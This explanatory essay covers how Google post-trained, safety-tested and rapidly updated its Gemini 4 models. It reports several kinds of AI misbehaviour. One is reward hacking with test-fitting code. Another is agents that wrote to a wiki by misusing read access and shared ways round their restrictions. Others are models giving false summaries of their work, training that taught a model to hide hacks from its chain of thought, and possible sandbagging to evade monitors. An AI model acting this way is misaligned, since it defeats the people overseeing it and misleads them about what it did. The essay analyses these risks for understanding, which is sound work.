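- A: 0.8 × e^0 = 0.80
- B: 0.2 × e^2 ≈ 1.48
- Share of B: 1.48 / (0.80 + 1.48) ≈ 0.65

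So the model should give B about 65% of the time. It may seem odd that it shouldn't always give B, the only answer with any reward, but the penalty makes that a bad bargain:

| How often the model gives B | Expected reward | Divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always giving B is worth no more than leaving the model unchanged. The best policy would give B more than 99.9% of the time with a β of 0.1, but only about 29% of the time with a β of 2. Some developers drop the penalty when they trust the checker.

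If B is wrong but gets past the checker, the calculation is the same, and the best policy still gives B 65% of the time. For example, a developer might ask for a program that sorts lists and test it on three lists. The model can write a real sorting program, or it can write one that recognises those three lists and prints the expected results. Both earn the full reward, but the second is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. The model will learn to do this if it finds the trick more often than it finds a real solution.

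### Long tasks with tools

To train an agent, developers put the model in a software environment and give it a task, such as fixing a fault in a large program. The model can read and edit files, run commands and see error messages. At the end, a checker gives one reward for the whole sequence, which may contain hundreds of actions.

A single score for a whole attempt gives little information about which decisions helped. If the agent made a good decision at step 12 and ruined the job at step 180, the training program lowers the probability of both. The good decision should show up more often in successful attempts, but this pattern takes many attempts to emerge, and each may last minutes or hours. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for each test that passes, but the agent could exploit any of these too.

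Reliability also matters far more for an agent than in a chat. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes it fail, it will finish a 50-step job about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so these figures are too low, but the way errors compound is still why developers put so much work into small gains and error recovery.

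An agent with tools also has more ways to cheat. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how, in June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents had to look things up on the web and were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to use their read access to write, then asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared tricks for getting round their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Whether or not these agents were in training at the time, a reward that depends only on the right answer would favour this behaviour.

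### Choosing a checkpoint

By the end of refinement, a developer has many checkpoints, and the latest is not always the best. Developers usually set minimum requirements, especially for safety, and then compare the checkpoints that meet them.

The choice of checkpoint depends on which skills the developers care about. Suppose one checkpoint scores 71 on coding and 88 on factual questions, and a later one scores 75 and 79. If both tests count equally, the earlier checkpoint has the higher average, 79.5 to 77. If coding counts three times as much, the later one is ahead, 76 to 75.25. A company like Google, with a reputation for weak coding, might well choose the later checkpoint and accept more factual errors.

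A checkpoint can also get the highest score by luck. If 20 equally good checkpoints each have a random error in their score with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Developers can guard against this by testing the top scorer again on new tasks, or by having their own staff use it for real work, as Google did when its engineers ran Antigravity on Gemini 4.

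Developers can select only for what they measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is unwelcome because developers read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing. No one knew about this ability when Google released the model in February, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

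### What Google has disclosed about training Gemini

The steps above are general practice among AI developers. Google has confirmed the outline for Gemini but few of the details. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the model's post-training data included instruction-tuning data (requests with example answers), reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. This list doesn't show how much of each Google used or in what order.

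The sentence may not even tell us much about Gemini 3 Pro in particular. Google used nearly the same one in its public summary of the training content for Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, so it looks like standard company wording.

Google was a little more specific about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model for very hard problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also lists examples of tool use among the post-training data. The company trained the model with what it called novel reinforcement learning techniques, which could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It gave the model access to a curated collection of good mathematical solutions.

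Jack Rae, the technical lead for "thinking" in Gemini, explains in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025) that earlier models spent a fixed amount of computation between receiving a request and starting to answer, however hard the request was. Gemini now generates intermediate text before it answers. This stage can run to tens of thousands of steps, and the model learns when to stop.

Google teaches Gemini to do this by reinforcement learning after pre-training. It gives the model many different tasks and a positive or negative reward depending on whether it solves them. Rae said the team had not been sure that such a vague signal would work, or how much structure to impose on the reasoning. In one early run, on a problem about predicting integers, the model proposed a formula, tested it, found that it did not hold and tried something else, although reinforcement learning had only encouraged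 it in a general way to reach correct answers. Rae also admitted that Gemini models sometimes overthink, which wastes time and money even when the answer is right.

Rae seems to use "post-training" more narrowly than most people. He presented thinking as an addition to pre-training and post-training, the two older ways of improving a model, and associated post-training with better and more varied human feedback. This makes Kavukcuoglu's September remark harder to interpret, because a model in "early post-training" may have been trained on only its first examples and preference data, or it may already have been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

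Four of Gemini's leaders talked about their methods in May 2026, when Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, published an edited transcript of the conversation between Kavukcuoglu, Dean, Shazeer, Vinyals and their colleague Logan Kilpatrick. (The transcript has the same joke about twins under two different names, so it may not be completely reliable about who said what.)

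Vinyals said he had been surprised that Google could pack the intelligence of its Pro model into Flash generation after generation, and that a new Flash often outperformed the previous Pro. The technique behind this is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The larger model's probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone, because they also indicate which wrong answers were nearly right. Vinyals recalled an experiment, long before Gemini, in which he and his colleagues trained 50 image models on 300 million images. Some specialized in cars and others in wild animals. A single model distilled from all 50 was much more accurate than any single model trained directly on the images.

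Much less is public about Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, but its section on model training, which begins on page 8, takes up only about a page. That is enough space to name the methods, but hardly enough to describe the data, rewards and settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. The section is also part of a chapter on safety measures, so it is presumably meant to explain how training makes the model safer.

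Argon also has a model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 13 October, the day the public release began. Google describes its model cards as simple overviews. Interviews have added a few facts, such as the dates of the training stages, the model's use in Antigravity and the part that AI systems played in the work. Faisal (2026) reported the last of these in November, in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The outline of the training recipe is public, but Google does not appear to have published Gemini 4's size, the amount of data, the definitions of its rewards or the stage of training at which it saved the checkpoint that became Argon.

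### Why an early version can be worth releasing

Kavukcuoglu's plan to release early post-trained versions makes sense technically. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, which Google had already paid for by September. If Gemini 4's base model was much better than Gemini 3's, a short period of post-training could produce a better assistant than a long period could with the older base.

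Post-training also tends to improve a model quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose every doubling of training time adds three points to a test score. Going from one week to eight would add nine points, while making customers wait another eight weeks would add only three.

The commercial value of an early version depends on whether it is better than the model customers already have. Google had discarded its candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. An early Gemini 4 had to meet the same standard, and if it did, Google had little reason to keep customers on Gemini 3.8 Flash while it finished refining the new model.

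The timing suggests that Google did release an early version. 凤凰网 placed Gemini 4 at the beginning of post-training on 23 September. Google announced Argon seven days after that date and opened it to the public 20 days after it. The public model therefore had at most about three weeks more training than the one Kavukcuoglu was talking about, and probably less, because Google also needed time to test it.

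Updates can follow quickly because developers continue from the pre-trained model, or from a later checkpoint, instead of starting again. Several teams can also work from the same checkpoint at once, with one improving coding and another factual accuracy, and then combine their results. An update can still be expensive, since reinforcement learning on long tasks uses a lot of computing power, but it avoids the largest single expense, which is pre-training.

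Google has done this before with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture. The company published the two cards 93 days apart. The phrase "based on" doesn't specify which checkpoint of Gemini 3 Pro Google started from, but it strongly suggests that the company did not pre-train a new model from scratch.

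An early release also brings in feedback that a laboratory can't produce by itself. In the May conversation that The Transcript Desk published, Dean compared Gemini with Google Search, whose failings the company has learned about for years from users' behaviour. Kilpatrick warned that a team working in isolation on its benchmark scores ends up optimising for the benchmarks, and may even let the test questions leak into the training data. Kavukcuoglu agreed that "you don't want to build intelligence in a black box". He was already making this argument four months before he announced the early release of Gemini 4, so it was not just an excuse for hurrying, although it did suit the head of a laboratory that was behind.

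OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o is a warning that user feedback reflects what users like, which is not always what helps them. Dean spoke of using the statistics to find weak areas and then working on those, which is safer than using users' ratings directly as a reward.

Companies can also make up for some of an early model's weaknesses without further training. xAI put a fixed instruction restating its safety policy before every request that developers sent to Grok 4 Fast, and added filters to catch abusive requests. A company can change an instruction or a filter in hours. This approach works best for harmful requests, which a filter can recognise, but a filter can't make a model better at programming.

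### What an early release risks

The most likely drawback is that the model's skills will be uneven. Post-training improves the skills developers have worked on, and in the early weeks they won't have got to all of them. A model may solve a difficult mathematical problem and then ignore a simple instruction about format.

Average scores can hide this, especially for agents. Raising reliability per step from 98% to 99% adds only one point on a test of single steps, but in the example above it raised the share of 50-step jobs finished from 36% to 61%. The last few points that a developer gives up by releasing early may therefore matter most in long programming tasks, where Google most needed to catch up.

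The day after Google announced Gemini 4, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model did worse in real use than its impressive scores suggested. Google stood by the model's performance. Uneven post-training would produce that pattern, but so would too much attention to benchmarks, and we can't tell from the complaint alone which was the cause.

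Reward hacking is a more serious danger, because a model that learns to exploit rewards in one kind of task may do the same in others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless reward hacking also hacked rewards when doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the models may have recognised that they were being tested, and they present the result as some evidence rather than proof. If it holds, a developer that finds a loophole in one coding task can't assume that the damage is limited to that task.

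*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro, provides a similar hint. Across many models, those that cheated more often on agent tasks were also more likely to make up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that does not exist. A general tendency to bluff would explain this correlation, but so would a common cause, such as a developer that cared more about scores than honesty. The study also found that models often misrepresented their work without any sign of a plan in the chain of thought, so a developer who read the reasoning for signs of deceit would miss it. Typically, a model noted that it would now summarise what it had done, then gave a false summary.

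According to the passage from the Argon report that Cheng quotes, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to find out what happens when training puts pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run in which Google hid the thoughts, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the pressure on the thoughts probably taught the model to mention its hacks less often.

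The result comes from one small run, and Google didn't claim that Argon behaves this way. But it complicates the case against early releases, because more training made that model worse in a way that matters for safety, and an early checkpoint would have been easier to supervise than a late one. For reward hacking, the later updates may be more worrying than the early version.

Updates can also weaken a model's existing skills. All of a model's abilities depend on the same internal numbers, so adjusting them to improve one ability may damage another. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. The β penalty limits it by keeping the model close to where it started, and developers also mix older kinds of tasks into the new training. Vinyals said at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash that the release had concentrated on coding while preserving and improving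 the model's other capabilities, so Google is evidently aware of the problem.

Such losses are easy to overlook because the total score doesn't show them. Suppose the old checkpoint solves 700 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one solves 730. The new model might solve everything the old one did plus 30 more tasks, or it might solve 110 new tasks and fail 80 that used to work. In the second case, a company that relied on some of those 80 tasks has a broken product. Developers can look for such losses by comparing results task by task, and they can keep the old version available for customers who need it.

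Frequent updates leave less time for these comparisons. Each checkpoint is a slightly different model, so test results for one may not hold for the next, whether the tests measure coding or dangerous capabilities. A company that promises rapid updates therefore has to test quickly or decide which earlier results it can still rely on.

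## How Gemini 4 passed from safety testing to the public

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a week after Kavukcuoglu's interview, and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. It opened the model to everyone else on 13 October. Google had begun its safety tests before the interview, so it had more than 20 days to measure what Gemini 4 could do. It had much less time to test the final safeguards, because it was still adjusting them when it announced the model.

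### Who got Argon, and when

Kavukcuoglu announced Argon in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a post on Google's blog. He described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". The first outsiders to get it were members of the Fairwind Program, Google's scheme for trusted cyber defenders. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these members and Google's own teams would have a version without cyber guardrails, the restrictions that stop a model from helping with hacking.

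Google had not confirmed a date for the general launch, Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The company said only that subscribers to AI Ultra, its top plan, and developers who pay to use its models would get access next.

| Date | Who could use the model | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Google's engineers | Google was testing the model and building safeguards |
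| 30 September | Fairwind members and Google's own teams | This version had no cyber guardrails, and Google was still adjusting those for the wider release |
| 13 October | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers | Google had strengthened the guardrails and published a model card |

The second stage came sooner than the announcement had suggested. Kavukcuoglu's post of 13 October, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announced the model's release to consumers as well as developers and businesses, on a page Google titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". If paying customers did get the model first, they had it less than two weeks before everyone else.

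Google set an introductory price for developers of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is a third more than it charged for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both prices double after the introductory period. Cached input, which is text the model has already processed and stored, costs 95% less. This discount matters most for agents, because they resend the same files and instructions at every step. An agent job with 2 million input tokens, 1.8 million of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens would cost $1.58 at the introductory prices and $3.16 afterwards, if the discount stays the same.

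### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks, to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google released it without safeguards. To set each level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe.

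| Risk | Kind of level | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| The same weapons | Tracked | It helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None set |
| Cyber attacks | Critical | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
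| Manipulation | Critical, exploratory | It can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do when the stakes are high | 2+ |
| Stealth and awareness of its situation | Tracked | Without safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control | None set |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
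| Automating AI research | Critical | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The last column is about protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A thief who copied them could remove any safeguards Google had trained into the model. The levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, except for 2+, which is Google's own and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

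There is no tracked level for cyber attacks, so a model just short of the critical cyber level counts as acceptable under the framework without further safeguards. Google's other safety policies still apply.

Google normally has to compare a new frontier model with these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It relies mainly on early warning evaluations, which test whether a model poses a particular threat, such as being able to carry out the steps of a certain kind of cyber attack. A capable model may do badly on such a test only because it has poor tools or too little computing time, so Google tries to provide the tools and computing power that people would probably use with the released model.

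Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which has to be low enough that no model crosses the critical level before the next full assessment. As a simplified example, suppose a score of 80 on some test would put a model at the critical cyber level, scores rise by five points a month, and the next full assessment is three months away. The alert should then be at 65. If scores start rising by eight points a month, Google has to lower the alert to 56 or test more often. The real levels are not test scores, and Google also uses expert judgement to decide when a model has reached an alert threshold.

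When a model reaches a threshold, Google follows a set procedure:

1. It assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan.
2. It builds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking who its users are and watching for misuse. It then tests how well they stand up to attack.
3. It estimates the risk that remains. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
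4. An internal governance body decides whether to accept the risk. Google can't release the model outside the company until it does.
5. After the release, Google watches for incidents and revises its assessment if necessary.

The procedure leaves Google a lot of discretion. Google doesn't define "acceptable" as a number, its own staff make the decision, and it concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It can also respond to an alert by changing the threshold, if it judges the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Changing the threshold is sensible if a test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a company in a hurry proceed despite an alert.

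Google decides whether a model has reached a level by comparing the model's help with what people could do without any generative AI. When it decides whether to release the model, it can also consider what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That's reasonable for a single release. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify its own release, and safeguards across the industry may weaken towards the lowest standard.

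### What Google tested Argon for

Google assessed Argon for all four kinds of misuse and loss-of-control risk in the framework: weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and AI research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* compares the model with the critical levels for each risk, and with the tracked levels. Outside organisations also tested Argon for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

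Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from end to end, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Together, these findings put Argon below both critical levels for AI research. But the finding on acceleration is weak evidence about Argon itself, because a model only a few weeks old has had little chance to change the pace of research. It is better evidence about the models Google was using before.

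Biology is a more immediate worry, because an earlier Gemini model had already beaten human experts on a test of practical virology methods that could serve both medicine and weapons. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs the test, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, was the first model it had tested to outscore every expert who took it. An unreleased OpenAI model was the second, with a score of 52%.

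Argon was Google's next flagship, so it would be surprising if it were much worse at virology. But making a weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as answers to hard questions. Google's critical level depends on how much a model helps people with modest resources to cause harm, and a test of knowledge alone can't measure that.

Other companies have this problem too. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several leading laboratories have restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

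Google also had to test the safeguards, separately from the model's abilities. It checked whether they caught the requests they should and whether they withstood jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Before the broad release, people inside and outside Google attacked the safeguards to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. They focused on the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyber attacks and weapons.

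A model can still be vulnerable even if every red-team attack on it fails. If testers try 300 jailbreaks and none works, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is roughly a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row. An attacker who could make 500 independent attempts at that rate would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why companies also watch for suspicious accounts after a release and close them, to limit how many attempts an attacker can make.

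A model might also recognise that it is in a test and deliberately do badly. Google examined this possibility in the weapons section of its report. If a model hid its abilities, a longer test of the same kind would produce more misleading scores.

Zorz reported that Google also has monitors that watch Argon's reasoning and actions, and stop it when necessary. Such monitors are useful against an agent that starts doing something dangerous partway through a long task. But they depend partly on the model writing down what it is doing, and Google's small experiment on the chain of thought suggests that training can discourage this. Watching actions as well as reasoning reduces this weakness, since an agent still has to act to do harm.

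### Why cyber defenders got it first

Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. To fix a security flaw, a defender has to find it in the code and usually write an input that triggers it, to prove that the flaw is real. The defender then writes a patch and checks that the input no longer works. An attacker also has to find the flaw and trigger it, but does not need to patch it.

A guardrail that stops attackers from writing the triggering input therefore also hinders defenders. Google restricted who could use the unguarded model instead of trying to distinguish good requests from bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, likewise advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. The group's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* notes that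 AI can speed up finding and patching flaws but may also enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill.

Google says Argon can find critical flaws, confirm that they are real and patch them without human help. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in one case the model found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it, according to Google.

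The discovery came from a free scanning programme run by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. In another test, Wiz had Argon probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google's specialised security model, at mapping possible points of attack, finding flaws and proving they were real. The results are useful, but Wiz is hardly independent, and Google did not name the hospital software or say whether anyone had fixed it.

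The defenders had Argon for 13 days before the public did. That may be enough time for a company that controls its own servers to find a serious flaw, fix it and install the fix everywhere. It is much less useful for software that thousands of other organisations have to update themselves. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and many users then take weeks or months to install the fix. A hospital, for example, may have to test an update before installing it on a machine that patients depend on.

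A patch can help attackers for a while, because they can often find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one, then attack anyone who has not updated. AI also speeds up this comparison, so finding many flaws in two weeks leaves people with many fixes to install quickly.

The head start also couldn't protect anyone from other companies' models. Argon tied for first place on one test of fixing security flaws, so at least one rival was about as good at it. OpenAI has said it could not rule out that one of its systems had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability under its safety policy, one step above its rating for earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol. The two companies define their levels differently, so the ratings are of little use for comparing Argon with OpenAI's models, but attackers did have alternatives to Argon.

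Small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software presumably gained little, unless someone in the programme checked their code. Trusted access also creates a risk, because a partner's employee could misuse the unguarded model or an intruder could get into a partner's account. Google limits that risk by choosing the partners and keeping the group small.

Google was following a precedent set on 7 April, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Under its framework, Google can add safeguards before a model reaches the critical cyber level, so the staged release alone does not prove that Argon had reached it.

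On balance, the head start was worth having. Ordinary users waited less than two weeks longer, and attackers with Argon can't use the flaws that defenders fixed in that time. Google also got feedback on the guardrails from people who know how attackers work. But 13 days is far too short to make the world's software safe, so most of the protection after 13 October had to come from the guardrails.

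### The US government's pre-release process

Google had been discussing model testing with the US government since at least July. It said it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release.

The process stems from an executive order of June 2026. The order sets out a "voluntary framework" under which the government can access the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). It also contains an explicit disclaimer that it creates no licensing requirement, so on paper Google could have declined to take part and released Argon anyway.

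Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, and the events of the summer partly support this. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After this, a company would have been taking a considerable risk if it refused to cooperate, even though the order described cooperation as voluntary.

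There is also a good case that this isn't a licensing system. A company that needs a licence can't legally sell its product without one, and the order creates no such rule. The Commerce Department used a power it already had, and could have used it against Anthropic without any voluntary framework. OpenAI complied with a request rather than a command.

Still, the disclaimer settles only the legal question. Companies care about whether they can safely release a model that the government objects to, and after June they probably could not. In one respect the arrangement is harder to deal with than an ordinary licence, because applicants usually know a licence's conditions. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

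This secrecy makes it hard to judge what the process added to Argon's safety. Google's participation does not show which tests officials ran, how long they had or whether they asked for changes, and it does not amount to government approval of the model.

The dates suggest that officials probably did not have a nearly finished Argon for the full 30 days. Thirty days before the public release was 13 September, ten days before Kavukcuoglu's interview, and Gemini 4 was reportedly still in early post-training when he spoke. Thirty days before the first release to defenders was 31 August. The government either got a less finished checkpoint, and perhaps newer ones later, or had the model for less than the 30-day maximum.

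### Did 20 days leave room for meaningful testing?

By Google's account, the testing took longer than the 20 days. Kavukcuoglu said on 23 September that safety tests were already under way. A week later Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills that Google's staff had been testing the model "in recent weeks", and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. Google also said that it had to release the model in stages to make such capabilities available safely.

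The framework lets Google test checkpoints throughout development, so it did not have to wait for the final version to begin. If an early checkpoint was far below a critical level and a later one was only slightly more capable, Google could reasonably rely on much of the earlier testing.

Running the tests need not take long, even though Argon can write up to a million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 for earlier models. A million-token answer would take nearly three hours at 100 tokens a second, but Google can run thousands of tests at the same time. The human work is slower because experts have to examine long attempts to see whether a dangerous-looking plan would work, and a red team needs time to invent new attacks after Google has blocked the old ones.

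The schedule looks tightest for the guardrails. Google was still adjusting them on 30 September with feedback from early testers, and it released the model to the public 13 days later. Any tests of the final guardrails, any resulting changes and the internal decision to release had to fit into that period. Google can automate many of these checks, so 13 days is not absurdly short, but it gives outsiders little time to attack a system, report what they found and then attack the corrected version.

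The release to defenders may have come before the full assessment. The framework has an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the remaining risk. If Google used the exception for Fairwind, it could have finished comparing Argon with the critical levels as late as 13 October. That release might count as low-risk because the group was small, but the model lacked cyber guardrails.

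Google's record gave critics grounds for suspicion. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and still had not published one on 9 April. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. When Google published a model card, an AI governance expert called it meagre and worrisome.

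At that time Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". According to Fortune, the expert worried that this would leave out versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The same concern applies to Gemini 4, because Google planned to update it quickly and had already given defenders a version different from the public one.

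The framework partly addresses the concern about updates. Google has to compare each new version with the last fully assessed version, not just the previous update, so small improvements should not add up unnoticed. However, Google itself decides whether the difference is large enough to require another full assessment.

Google had improved its reporting by the time of Argon. In November 2025, it had published a separate framework report for its previous flagship, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Google DeepMind dates Argon's model card to the day of the public release. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published two hours after that day's launch announcement. Publishing on the day is much better than publishing weeks late, but independent researchers still could not examine Google's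 reasoning before the public had the model.

Google could also have decided not to release Argon at all. Mills reported that OpenAI had just abandoned a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security problems. Google kept that option open on 30 September by announcing no date for the general launch. Cancelling the release would have been much harder if Kavukcuoglu had promised a particular day.

The 20 days were probably enough to find out whether Argon was close to a critical level, given the tests Google had already done. They were less adequate for testing how well the guardrails would withstand determined attackers. More time would have helped, but no red team can try everything that millions of users will, so Google would still have had to learn part of the answer after the release.

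## The updates that followed and the part AI played in them

Google released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 10 and 18 November. Carbon was a direct replacement for Argon, while Hydrogen and Neon were cheaper models for other kinds of work. At the end of the month, Kavukcuoglu credited the gains and the faster schedule to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. AI did help, but Google has not published how much time it saved, and more ordinary causes can explain much of the pace.

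### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Google announced Carbon in October with an emphasis on cybersecurity, according to Newsroom America, and made it generally available on 10 November. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe it as a model for complex work in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Like Argon, it has a separate version for approved cyber defenders.

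Hydrogen came out two days later. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". It is the fast, cheap model for jobs such as debugging, where a programmer may ask for many small changes in a row. In *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*, Rojas (2026) explained that Google reserves Carbon and Argon for longer and deeper reasoning.

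Neon followed on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) places it between Carbon and Hydrogen in ability and cost.

The prices below come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices to developers.

| Model | Public release | Main use | Price per million tokens, input / output |
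|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | Coding, office work and cyber defence | $4 / $20 |
| Carbon | 10 November | Long and difficult coding, science and cyber defence | $4 / $20 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Quick everyday coding and agents | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Neon | 18 November | Complex coding and business work at a lower cost | $3 / $15 |

Argon and Carbon are half price until 30 November. Of the three November models, Google's notices list only Hydrogen as free for developers to try.

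Google has not published the size of any of these models. The prices suggest that Hydrogen is the smallest, although a price also depends on what customers will pay. Speed is also hard to compare. Companies can reserve capacity from Google Cloud in fixed units, and one unit provides 685 tokens a second on Hydrogen and 345 on the cyber version of Neon. This ratio of almost exactly two to one matches the ratio between the listed prices of Hydrogen and ordinary Neon, so Google may have calculated the capacity from the price.

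Google says Neon finishes tasks three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). At standard prices, Neon's tokens cost 75% as much as Carbon's, so for that to hold, Neon would have to use about 20% fewer tokens on the same task (0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80). Carbon was still at half price when Neon came out, so if Google based its claim on standard prices, the same task cost about 20% more on Neon than on Carbon until the end of November.

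Customers can also combine the models in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, where Carbon can plan a job and review the code while Hydrogen writes and tests it. According to Google's figures, reported in DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？DeepMind新掌门人* (2026), this uses 24% less of a customer's quota and finishes tasks 19% faster.

### How fast were the releases?

After Argon's public release, Google released its next three models at intervals of 28, 2 and 6 days, an average of 12. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, 329 days before Argon, a gap about 27 times as long. Nobody can build and test a model like Hydrogen in the two days after releasing Carbon, so Google must have developed the November models side by side. The average interval is therefore a poor measure of how long any of them took to develop, or of how much faster Google had become.

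It is fairer to compare each model with the one that took over its job.

| Older model | Newer model | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Argon | 236 |
| Argon | Carbon | 28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hydrogen | 71 |

Google got faster at updating its largest models. Carbon followed Argon in less than a third of the time Gemini 3.1 Pro took to follow Gemini 3 Pro, and it kept up with Google's summer pace of about one Flash update a month.

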